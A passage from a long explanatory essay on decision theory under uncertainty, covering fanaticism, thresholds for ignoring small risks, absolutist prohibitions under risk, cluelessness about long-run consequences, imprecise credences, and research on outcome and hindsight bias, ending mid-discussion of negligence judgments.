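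The long-run argument doesn't support paying in Pascal's mugging, because nobody will meet enough muggers for the results to average out. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize outweighs any certain good, however unlikely the prize is. Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion, most of them in future generations. The gamble saves 10,000 people on average, so a charity that maximises expected lives saved will choose it and will almost certainly save nobody.

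One response is to put an upper limit on utility. If saving n people has a utility of n ÷ (n + 1 million), the total never reaches 1. Saving 1,000 people then scores about 0.001, while the long shot scores at most a billionth. But the same formula ranks a 50% chance of saving 99 million people above a 49.5% chance of saving all eight billion. It also gives less value to saving a person if the charity has already saved others. A higher limit would delay these results until more people were at stake, but it would also make the charity take longer shots seriously.

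Another option is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold. The verdict then depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Barrington imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who must never kill civilians but may ignore risks below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he must not fire. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. The chance of hitting each is 0.2%, so she may ignore both risks and fire.

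Small risks also add up. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 500 might accept a one-in-1,000 risk of death each day, and would more likely than not be dead within two years.

The remaining option is to accept fanaticism, and there is a surprisingly good argument for doing so. Suppose you can give a benefit to one person, chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. The second option will almost certainly benefit nobody, but each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get more from the second, so it is better for each of them.

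However, accepting fanaticism can undermine the case for maximising expected utility, which rests mainly on consistency. If the prizes in the St Petersburg game are amounts of utility instead of dollars, a ticket is worth more than any prize it could yield. The holder therefore knows in advance that the result will be disappointing, and would pay not to learn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who accept fanaticism break infinite versions of the sure-thing principle and may make a series of choices certain to leave them worse off.

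### Prohibitions and risk

Small probabilities are even more troublesome for people who believe that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks how sure a court must then be that a defendant is guilty. If the court may take no risk of punishing an innocent person, it can never convict anyone, but if the prohibition applies only when the court is certain that the defendant is innocent, it will hardly ever apply.

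If breaking the rule against killing has a utility of minus infinity, a tiny risk of breaking it has the same expected value as certain murder, because any nonzero probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity. Ranking the rule above everything else avoids this problem, but then people must minimise the risk of breaking it, whatever else they have to give up. They couldn't drive a friend to the airport if staying at home made them less likely to kill a pedestrian.

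The natural compromise would be to forbid an act only if its chance of breaking the rule exceeds a threshold, say 10%. Frank Jackson, who devised Jill's case, and Michael Smith argued against this idea in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can stop each avalanche only by shooting the skier. The bystander's moral theory permits killing a skier who means to cause the avalanche, but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent.

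| | Chance of killing an innocent person | Verdict with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Shoot the first skier** | 8% | Permitted |
| **Shoot the second skier** | 8% | Permitted |
| **Shoot both** | 1 − 0.92² = 15.4% | Forbidden |

The bystander may shoot either skier but not both, even though each shot saves ten people and neither affects the other. With a lower limit, the same problem would arise over a larger number of acts. If each convicted defendant has a 0.1% chance of being innocent, a court that convicts 1,000 people has a 63% chance of having punished at least one innocent person. As Huemer notes, a limit on the total risk would require courts to demand ever stronger proof as convictions accumulated.

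A defender of thresholds could say that the bystander should judge each shot separately, but then whether the bystander may shoot would depend on the number of bullets, which can hardly matter that much. If a single bullet could kill both skiers, firing it would be one act with a 15.4% risk, and so forbidden, while firing a separate bullet at each skier would be allowed.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers that the number of choices matters, not the number of shots. If the bystander could shoot either skier alone, killing both with one bullet counts as two choices, each with an acceptable risk. This reasoning doesn't apply if the bystander can only kill both or neither. The bystander then has a single choice, and must let twenty people die because the skiers can't be shot separately. Tarsney admits that this result is very counterintuitive.

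The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Aboodi, Borer and Enoch with a different reply, which applies the limit to the risk each person faces. Each skier has only an 8% chance of being wrongly killed, so the bystander may shoot both with any number of bullets. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians. With a 10% limit for each person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city.

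Thresholds also seem arbitrary, and Tarsney tries to derive one. Suppose you have tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. An absolutist ranks the possible results, from best to worst, as keeping a promise, enjoying the game with no promise to keep, painting with no promise to keep, and breaking a promise. Suppose the chance that you promised is at least 50%. For each result on this list, painting is then at least as likely as going to the game to turn out that well or better, and for some results it is more likely. So you should paint, however large or small the differences in value between the results. Below 50%, this argument doesn't show which to choose. A 50% threshold works better for promises than for punishment, since a judge shouldn't convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent.

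Huemer's own solution is to give prohibitions a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability of breaking them. Suppose each life saved counts as 1, killing an innocent skier counts as −50, and a guilty skier's death counts as 0. Shooting one skier then scores 10 − 0.08 × 50 = 6, and shooting both scores 20 − 0.16 × 50 = 12, so the conflict disappears. But the prohibition is no longer absolute, because killing someone known to be innocent would be right if it saved more than fifty people.

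An absolutist can avoid that result by capping the benefits instead. If saving lives can never score more than 100 and killing an innocent person scores −1,000, no number of lives saved will justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify an act with just under a 10% risk of doing so. The drawback, as with any upper limit on utility, is that further lives hardly count once the total is near 100.

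Some people who believe in prohibitions object to using expected value at all. Suppose a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone. Many would say that the driver wronged the people on the road by endangering them, even though the journey ended as a safe one would have. The expected value method assigns each outcome a utility without regard to what else might have happened, so it treats the drunk journey and the safe one as equally good once they are over. Defenders of the method could count the danger as part of the outcome, but the utilities would then depend on the probabilities they are multiplied by.

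## Can expected value settle anything when long-term consequences are unknown?

To calculate an expected value, an agent needs a probability for every outcome that matters. Doctors can estimate from records how likely a procedure is to hurt, but not how sending the patient home on Tuesday instead of Wednesday will affect the next thousand years, though those effects are part of the outcome too.

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses this gap to attack consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The argument starts from how easily small acts change who is born. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of you arrive everywhere a little later, and you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and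 even a short delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. So a different child is born, who lives a different life and has different children.

If stopping to help someone changes who is later born, everything those people do is a consequence of stopping, and their number grows with each generation. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, almost nobody can ever tell whether an act is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) explains how Lenman applies this to Hitler. Starting the Holocaust changed who was later born on a vast scale, so a consequentialist can't tell whether it was wrong. Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false, because we can all tell that it was wrong.

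In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a German priest's story about a colleague who, as a boy, saved another boy from drowning in the Danube. The colleague said the other boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, the rescue looks disastrous in hindsight, but even that judgment is provisional because the consequences are still unfolding and nobody will ever see all of them.

### Do the hidden effects fade or cancel out?

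Moore suggested that an act's effects become trivial with time, and the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves answers that the effects of changing who is born don't fade. The idea that effects fade is more plausible if the world contains real chance, because each act then only makes some futures more likely, and two acts might eventually make much the same futures likely. But this would be a similarity in the probabilities of consequences, so it helps people who judge by expected value more than it helps Moore.

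Others have hoped that the good and bad hidden effects cancel out. According to Greaves, Tyler Cowen (2006) thought that this answers the objection at least for "big" actions. Suppose an act has a million hidden effects, each independently and equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. Their total averages zero, but its standard deviation is 1,000. If the act's visible benefit is 10, it has only a 50.4% chance of turning out better than doing nothing. If the visible benefit is 3,000, the chance is 99.9%, which supports Cowen. But the spread grows with the number of effects. With a hundred million of them, an act with a visible benefit of 3,000 has only a 62% chance of turning out better.

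Another response is to count fewer things as consequences. We wouldn't ordinarily say that a shopkeeper who sells a steak knife causes the murder a customer later commits with it, because the customer freely chose to commit it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, this strays from the spirit of consequentialism, because people have the same reason to relieve a famine whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

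A consequentialist could also accept that we don't know the long-term consequences of our actions. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that this ignorance should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. This argument may defend the claim that consequentialism is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

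### Why expected value seems to answer Lenman

Someone who judges by expected value can accept that hidden effects usually decide which act turns out best. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator who kills ten million people in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. If you give each possibility a credence of one in a billion, both acts carry 0.01 expected deaths from this source, so it gives you no reason to prefer either one. The same is true of every other hidden effect with no known connection to either act. In the earlier example, the million hidden effects add nothing to the expected value of helping, which is still the 10 from its visible effects.

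Lenman objects that this depends on a principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal credence to possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. Without such a rule, we couldn't criticise someone who was arbitrarily 90% confident that helping would be the act that produces the dictator.

An unrestricted principle of indifference contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that a book has a cover of a single colour. Your credence that it is red should be a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten named colours. Quantities raise the same problem. Suppose a car covers a kilometre at somewhere between 30 and 60 km/h, so it takes between one and two minutes. The chance that it went faster than 45 km/h is a half if you are indifferent between speeds, but a third if you are indifferent between times, because a car going at 45 km/h takes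 80 seconds.

Greaves admits that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but thinks that some restricted version must be true. If all you know about a coin is that someone is about to toss it, any credence in heads other than a half seems arbitrary. Medical statistics often start from similar assumptions about what to believe before a trial, so a patient who rejected them all would have no grounds for accepting a doctor's estimate. Indifference is especially well suited to the dictator stories, because every story in which helping leads to the dictator has an exact counterpart in which walking past does. Mason is less confident in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), arguing that the principle has no independent defence, but that practical rationality can't do without it, so giving it up would damage much more than consequentialism.

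Lenman also argues that a consequentialist's only possible reason for deciding by expected value is that doing so actually produces the best results, and that we are clueless about whether it does. This is a fair objection to people who share Moore's criterion and use expected value as a decision procedure, but it doesn't apply to those whose criterion of rightness is expected value itself.

### When the evidence conflicts

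Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness, because the evidence about hidden effects is symmetrical. Cluelessness is complex when we have some reason to think that one act's hidden effects will tend to be better, some reason to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

The main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rate it highly because nets save young children's lives. Saving these children also affects population size, but researchers disagree about how much, since parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. A larger population could strain the environment. It could also produce more inventions, and some philosophers think that additional happy lives are good in themselves. Foreign funding might also make governments less likely to provide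 health care, and citizens less likely to demand it.

The principle of indifference doesn't justify assigning equal probabilities to the world having too many people and having too few. The arguments for the two views aren't symmetrical, and someone who finds them inconclusive doesn't have to be exactly 50% confident in either.

Mogensen compares the nets with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that arranges treats for seriously ill children, which cost about $7,500 each on average. In 2018, GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that donors who want to do the most good should choose the nets. Mogensen replies that saving a life is better than granting a wish if all else is equal, but that nobody knows whether all else is equal.

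A very small effect on a very large outcome can reverse the ranking. Suppose a donation saves one child, and humanity's future will contain ten quadrillion lives (1 followed by 16 zeros) unless we go extinct first.

| Effect of the donation on the probability of extinction | Expected change in future lives | Total, including the child |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | +1 |
| **Lower by 2 in ten quadrillion** | +2 | +3 |
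| **Higher by 1 in ten quadrillion** | −1 | 0 |
| **Higher by 2 in ten quadrillion** | −2 | −1 |

No study of bed nets could detect a change that small or determine its direction. This donor doesn't know whether the tiny probability favours giving or not giving, whereas Pascal's mugger made clear which option it favoured.

If evidence like this is common, showing that simple cluelessness is harmless doesn't achieve much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exact symmetry may not be the normal case. Helping an old lady across the road might make onlookers a little kinder, or encourage her to cross roads she shouldn't. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), goes further and argues that Greaves's distinction fails altogether.

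Some people conclude that donors should try to protect the long-term future directly, for instance by reducing the risk of extinction. Mogensen doubts that this escapes the problem. Nobody can observe the results of such projects in time to learn from them, so donors must rely on intuitions, which have a poor record where people have been able to check them.

Greaves takes seriously the simplest response, that a rational person settles on a credence and then maximises expected value as usual. People do something like this when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and those choices also involve conflicting reasons about distant effects. Someone paralysed by every such choice would seem unwell, not especially rational. But two donors with the same evidence could settle on slightly different credences and reach opposite conclusions about the nets, and neither could show that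 the other had made a mistake.

### Replacing one probability with a set

Many philosophers think that vague evidence calls for vague credences. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Yet both choices seem sensible to people who prefer known odds.

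One way to represent such a state of mind is with a set of all the probability functions that are consistent with the evidence. Each function assigns an exact probability to every possibility. For the urn, the set would include functions that give black no chance, functions that give it a two-thirds chance, and those in between. An option then has a different expected value on each function, and there may be no fact about which value is correct.

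Suppose a large donation could either save 100 children by providing bed nets or grant wishes worth as much as one life. Saving the children will also have a long-run effect worth either +1,000 or −1,000 lives, and the evidence is consistent with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance that this effect is good. The table also includes a charity that takes nets away, with effects opposite to those of providing them, to test how permissive each rule is.

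| | 40% chance that the long-run effect is good | 50% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give nets** | −100 | **100** | **300** |
| **Grant wishes** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Take nets away** | **100** | −100 | −300 |

The first figure, for example, is 100 + 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −100. The highest score in each column is in bold.

Under a *supervaluational* rule, a claim about what the donor may do is true if it holds on every function, false if it fails on every function, and otherwise indeterminate. Granting wishes is definitely forbidden, because on every function some other option is better. Whether the donor may give nets is indeterminate, because that is the best option on two functions but not on the third. Whether the donor may take nets away is also indeterminate. Greaves tentatively prefers this account because it explains why such choices are so uncomfortable, since the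 donor has to act even though there is no definite fact about what is permitted.

*Maximality* permits an option unless some other option is better on every function. Here it permits all three, including wishes, which are never the best option, and taking nets away, which nobody would defend. It would rule out taking nets away if there were also a family planning charity that scored 150, 10 and −100, because that charity would score higher in every column. But Mogensen thinks our uncertainty about the far future is so deep that, for almost any pair of charities, the one that looks worse has the higher expected value on some reasonable function. On this rule, an impartial donor needn't prefer saving lives to granting wishes. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the donor should prefer saving lives, but knows of no convincing decision theory that implies this without understating the uncertainty.

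Maximality also has trouble with series of choices. Adam Elga imagines two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if a person's credence in the claim ranges from 20% to 80%, each bet has an expected value between −$5 and $10, so maximality permits the person to turn down both and give up the guaranteed $5.

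The rule *Γ-maxmin* (gamma-maxmin) does give a definite answer. It picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are −100 for nets, 1 for wishes and −300 for taking nets away, so the donor should grant wishes. This is strange, because wishes are not the best option on any function. Mogensen finds the rule too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality, even if people may follow it.

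A milder rule could average each option's highest and lowest values, which would give nets 100, wishes 1 and taking nets away −100. Nets stay ahead until the lowest value gets about three quarters of the weight. So vague credences can still lead to a definite, sensible recommendation. But the recommendation depends on the weight and, just as much, on the range of the functions. If the evidence left open every chance from 1% to 99%, nets would range from −880 to 1,080, and a little over half the weight on the lowest value would be enough to favour wishes.

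### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A set of probability functions still covers only the possibilities that the agent can name. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson call the inability to consider some relevant possibility "limited awareness". In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to destroy an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. The plan worked, but Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and never whether it might become a pest itself. Limited awareness can come from a gap in human knowledge or from forgetfulness.

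People who suspect that they have overlooked some outcomes can still allow for them. Steele and Stefánsson suggest adding a "subjective catch-all", an entry for whatever the agent may have missed. They discuss cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried on the necessary scale. Suppose the outcomes that scientists have thought of have an average value of +50, compared with 0 for leaving the atmosphere alone. If there is also a 10% chance of something unforeseen, with an average value of −600, the plan's expected value is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 600 = −15. Someone who maximises expected value can therefore reject a plan even when its foreseen outcomes are good on average.

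Steele and Stefánsson also defend a rule called Awareness Reflection. If you can predict how confident you might be in a claim after discovering new possibilities, your confidence now should be the average of those levels, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if you expect to end up either 80% or 40% confident that the spraying is safe, and think these equally likely, you should be 60% confident now. A similar rule applies to preferences. If you prefer the beach to staying at home, but expect to prefer home once you know more about the weather, you would pay to stop your better-informed self from choosing, which seems irrational. Neither rule applies if the discovery would change your values.

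The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls rules of this kind "awareness-relative", by analogy with belief-relative and evidence-relative ones. Under them, we judge a decision by the possibilities the agent could take into account at the time. When Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, its leaders had never heard that burning coal might warm the climate, so they could safely ignore that possibility. Their choice had the benefit of avoiding coal, but that doesn't show they judged well. A careless person who overlooks an obvious danger can also pass an awareness-relative test, so we need to ask separately whether that person should have stopped to think.

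We have to estimate the catch-all's probability and value from experience of similar situations. Conservationists can look up how often introduced species have caused trouble, but nobody has a comparable record of effects over thousands of years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares us to Neolithic people, who couldn't even have framed the important questions if they had tried to foresee their influence on the 21st century.

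In 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that we are clueless about the overall effects of our acts. If we care about those effects, the argument goes, we shouldn't follow our best guesses about them unless we have reason to think such guesses track the truth, and we are unaware of too much to have such a reason. For example, faster economic growth might make people more patient and cooperative, or it might worsen climate change, and it presumably has many other effects that nobody has thought of. Visible effects might still decide the matter. If our guesses about the rest were no better than a coin toss, we might treat the unknown effects as symmetrical and ignore them. The argument therefore also depends on the claim, which DiGiovanni's supporters accept, that the expected value of growth is indeterminate rather than neutral.

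### Can visible effects decide the matter?

Lenman described the visible effects as a drop in the ocean, suggesting that they are a weak reason to act. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, however, a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. If the hidden effects favour neither act, only the visible effects give us reasons to choose, and a child's life is a strong reason.

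This works for simple cluelessness. In complex cases, there are reasons to expect the hidden effects to be good and reasons to expect them to be bad, and a donor who counts only the child is deciding to ignore those reasons. Counting only the child may still be a sensible default for someone giving a few hundred dollars, who is unlikely to settle the population question by reading about it. A foundation with billions to spend has more reason to investigate.

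Some philosophers think near-term and distant effects come about in different ways. A bed net will protect a child in almost any circumstances, whereas its influence on some distant war depends on countless details. If this difference matters, complex cluelessness does not in principle threaten attempts to do good in the near term, though it remains a serious problem for attempts to improve the distant future.

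In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) look for a principled way to leave out the paralysing effects, an approach they call bracketing. The donor would set aside the people for whom the effects of the nets are unclear and act for the sake of the children who clearly benefit. Deciding whom to set aside is hard. Suppose an act gives a child 10 units of benefit. Either Ann or Ben also loses 30 units while the other gains 10, and the credence that Ann is the loser ranges from 10% to 90%. Ann's expected result then ranges from +6 to −26, and so does Ben's. Someone who considered each person separately would set both aside and go ahead for the child's sake. But Ann and Ben together are certain to lose 20 units, which is more than the child gains. Any workable version of bracketing therefore has to consider people in groups as well as individually.

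DiGiovanni has also discussed a wager in favour of following one's best guess. If rational people should have exact credences after all, a donor should follow their best guess. If vague credences are correct and the rule for them permits every option, following it is still permissible. But the rule may not be so permissive. If Γ-maxmin might be correct, a donor whose best guess favours nets could still be doing wrong by giving them.

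### Judging policies instead of single acts

In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can predict the consequences of a single act. The earlier figures show how this could happen. A single act with a visible benefit of 10 had only a 50.4% chance of turning out better than doing nothing. If people perform 40,000 such acts and the hidden effects are independent, the visible benefits add up to 400,000, while the standard deviation of the hidden total grows only 200-fold, from 1,000 to 200,000. Together, the acts then have about a 98% chance of turning out better than doing nothing.

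Repetition helps only if the hidden effects average zero. Suppose each act also has hidden long-run effects that average −20. Each act then loses 10 on average, and 40,000 of them together have about a 98% chance of turning out worse than doing nothing. The worry about bed nets and population is of this kind, because a policy of handing out nets would multiply any systematic effect on population along with the lives saved.

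Policies have the advantage that some of their effects are large enough to measure. A health ministry that distributes bed nets in some districts before others can compare death rates, birth rates and public spending on clinics after ten years. It could then greatly narrow part of its range of probabilities. But it will have no such data on the year 3000, or on whether a larger population then would be good.

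## What does a result show about the decision, and how far do people overread it?

People outside an operating theatre usually learn how an operation ended but not how the surgeon decided to go ahead with it. The result is then most of the evidence they have about the decision. Suppose that 90% of surgeons carefully check that a patient is fit for surgery and lose 2% of their patients, while the other 10% don't bother and lose 10%. Before the operation, a family that knows only these figures should think there is a 10% chance that their surgeon is careless. If the patient dies, Bayes' theorem raises this to 36%:

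P(careless, given a death) = (0.1 × 0.10) ÷ (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.010 ÷ 0.028 = 0.36

That is a good reason to ask for an inquiry, but not enough to conclude that the surgeon was careless, because careful surgeons are so much more common that their patients account for 64% of the deaths.

| What the family knows | Chance that the surgeon is careless |
|---|---|
| **No results yet** | 10% |
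| **One patient, who survived** | 9% |
| **One patient, who died** | 36% |
| **Two patients, who both died** | 74% |
| **Fifty patients, of whom one died** | 1% |
| **Fifty patients, of whom five died** | 88% |

The family learns almost nothing from a single survival, because most patients survive whether the surgeon is careful or careless. They can learn much more from a long record. A surgeon who has lost one of fifty patients is almost certainly careful, although that death would have looked suspicious on its own. These figures apply only if all the surgeons' patients are equally ill. Someone who didn't know that a surgeon took on the hardest cases would misread that surgeon's record.

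Results can also correct the probabilities that people use in later decisions. If six of the first ten patients who had procedure B were in pain, the doctor would have reason to doubt that the risk was only 10%. The doctor might then give the eleventh patient procedure A, although the first choice of B would still have been sound.

### When a result adds nothing

Unlike the family, a colleague who watched the surgeon make every check already knows that the surgeon was careful, so the death can't make carelessness any more likely. Someone with partial knowledge should change their estimate, but by less than the family should. If an audit had left the family 99% sure that the surgeon was careful, for example, a death would raise the chance of carelessness only from 1% to about 5%.

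In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish what only the agent knew from what the agent and the observer both know. A bad result may suggest that the agent had worrying information that the observer lacks, or that the agent reasoned poorly. Once the observer knows what the agent knew and how the agent reasoned, the result adds nothing to the assessment of the decision.

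To prove that people overread results, researchers therefore have to rule out the possibility that people who think worse of decisions that end badly are just drawing sensible conclusions about what the agent knew. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on judging by results for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that because bad decisions have bad results and this result was bad, the decision must have been bad. The argument is certainly invalid as a proof, but the family needs only evidence, and a death is evidence of carelessness as long as careless surgeons lose a larger share of their patients than careful ones do.

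### Seeing the past as predictable

People can overread a result in two ways. Hindsight bias is seeing an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is rating the same decision better or worse because of how it turned out. Someone can show outcome bias without hindsight bias. For example, they might accept that an operation carried only a small risk and still think less of the decision to operate because the patient died.

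Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible endings as true. All the students then estimated, from the facts in the account, how probable each ending had been.

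| Ending | Average estimate by students told no ending | Average estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| **British victory** | 34% | 57% |
| **Gurkha victory** | 21% | 38% |
| **Stalemate without a peace settlement** | 32% | 48% |
| **Stalemate with a peace settlement** | 12% | 27% |

Each of these groups had only about 20 students, but the results were consistent across the six versions of the experiment Fischhoff ran, which used four events. All 24 endings seemed more probable to the students who believed they had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending students read also affected which facts they considered relevant. Those who had read of a British victory gave an average relevance of 5.8 out of 7 to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, compared with 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory.

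Fischhoff recognised that some of this could be legitimate learning. Someone who knew of four similar wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing of another Gurkha victory. Nobody can say exactly how large a rise would be justified, because the true probability of victory in a war that happened only once is unknown.

Two follow-up experiments avoided this problem. Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer either as they would have without knowing it or as other students who didn't know it had answered. The correct answer to the second question was what those other students had said. Students who knew the ending overestimated how much they would have foreseen and how much the others had. Even if the ending had taught them something about Nepal, they had no reason to attribute that knowledge to people who hadn't heard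 the ending.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the first follow-up experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, and psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. However, later researchers have found hindsight bias using very different stories, so the case for it doesn't depend on that experiment alone.

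Hindsight bias also makes it harder to learn from experience. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who don't realise how much an event has changed their view of the world underestimate how much they have to learn. People who see no surprises in the past will be badly prepared for future ones.

### Rating the decision by its result

Baron and Hershey tested whether results affect people's opinion of a decision even when the probabilities are fixed. They described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain and had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The operation therefore gives him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the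 other the man dies.

Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions, from −3 for "incorrect and inexcusable" to 3 for "clearly correct". They gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, the average difference was 0.70. Each student saw both versions of each case, placed far apart in the list. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether results should affect the ratings, and seven said they should not, although results had influenced the ratings those seven gave.

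The students may have suspected that the operation was performed badly, or thought that the physician knew something more about the patient. Baron and Hershey addressed both possibilities in another experiment by stating that someone else performed the operation and that no further information was available. They also excluded the ratings of people who thought that results were relevant. The difference persisted, but was only about 3 points on a 60-point scale. Participants also predicted that the physicians with bad results would be slightly less competent in future.

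Simple gambles leave even less room for hidden information. Forty students read about a man who could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. A fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble, and the students could assume he knew nothing more than they did.

| | Average rating of his decision, from −30 to 30 |
|---|---|
| **He gambles and wins $300** | 7.5 |
| **He gambles and wins nothing** | −6.5 |
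| **He takes $200 and learns that he would have won nothing** | 15.1 |
| **He takes $200 and learns that he would have won $300** | 9.3 |

In both of the last two rows the man receives $200, yet the students thought less of his decision when the gamble he had turned down would have paid off. The spin of a fair wheel is no evidence of how well he thought beforehand, so this is a clear case of outcome bias.

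Baron and Hershey also devised a test in which the person with the worse result had made the better decision. They asked 111 students in a class on decision-making to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards. Each of them would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mixture. The classmate first picked the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one.

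If the first card was red, switching was a mistake, because a red card is evidence that the mystery deck contains many more. If every mixture was equally likely at first, the chance of another red card would be two in three, compared with one in two for the ordinary deck. If the first card was black, the chance would be only one in three, so switching was right. But when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half the students in each group didn't change their minds.

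Baron and Hershey suspect that people learn a useful rule, that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, and keep applying it where it doesn't hold. A result also draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. After a patient dies in surgery, the 8% risk of death may seem a stronger objection to operating than it did before, although the experiments only partly supported this explanation. A few participants treated luck as a personal quality, and one wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

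Samples of 20 or 40 students are too small to measure the size of an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after publicly registering their plan. Each participant saw only one version, as people usually do in life, and had to answer questions about the facts correctly before going on. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, a large effect (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77).

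On average, people still thought the operation had been the right decision when it killed the patient, but they were much less sure than when it succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without hearing the result, so they couldn't tell whether success had raised the ratings or failure had lowered them. They also used only one story, and the effect may be weaker in others.

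Most participants said that they *should* take the result into account, which complicates the idea that people who do so are failing by their own standards. Only 44 said that they shouldn't, and they were still influenced by it (d = 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1). The others may reject the foresight standard, but they answered just after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the ratings they had just given.

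Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it gave almost no evidence about whether the strategy was good.

### How a bad result turns into blame

Hindsight bias matters most when people judge negligence, because negligence depends on how serious a risk a reasonable person would have seen beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) had some people judge flood precautions in advance and others judge them after a flood. They linked blame to how probable the harm seemed afterwards.

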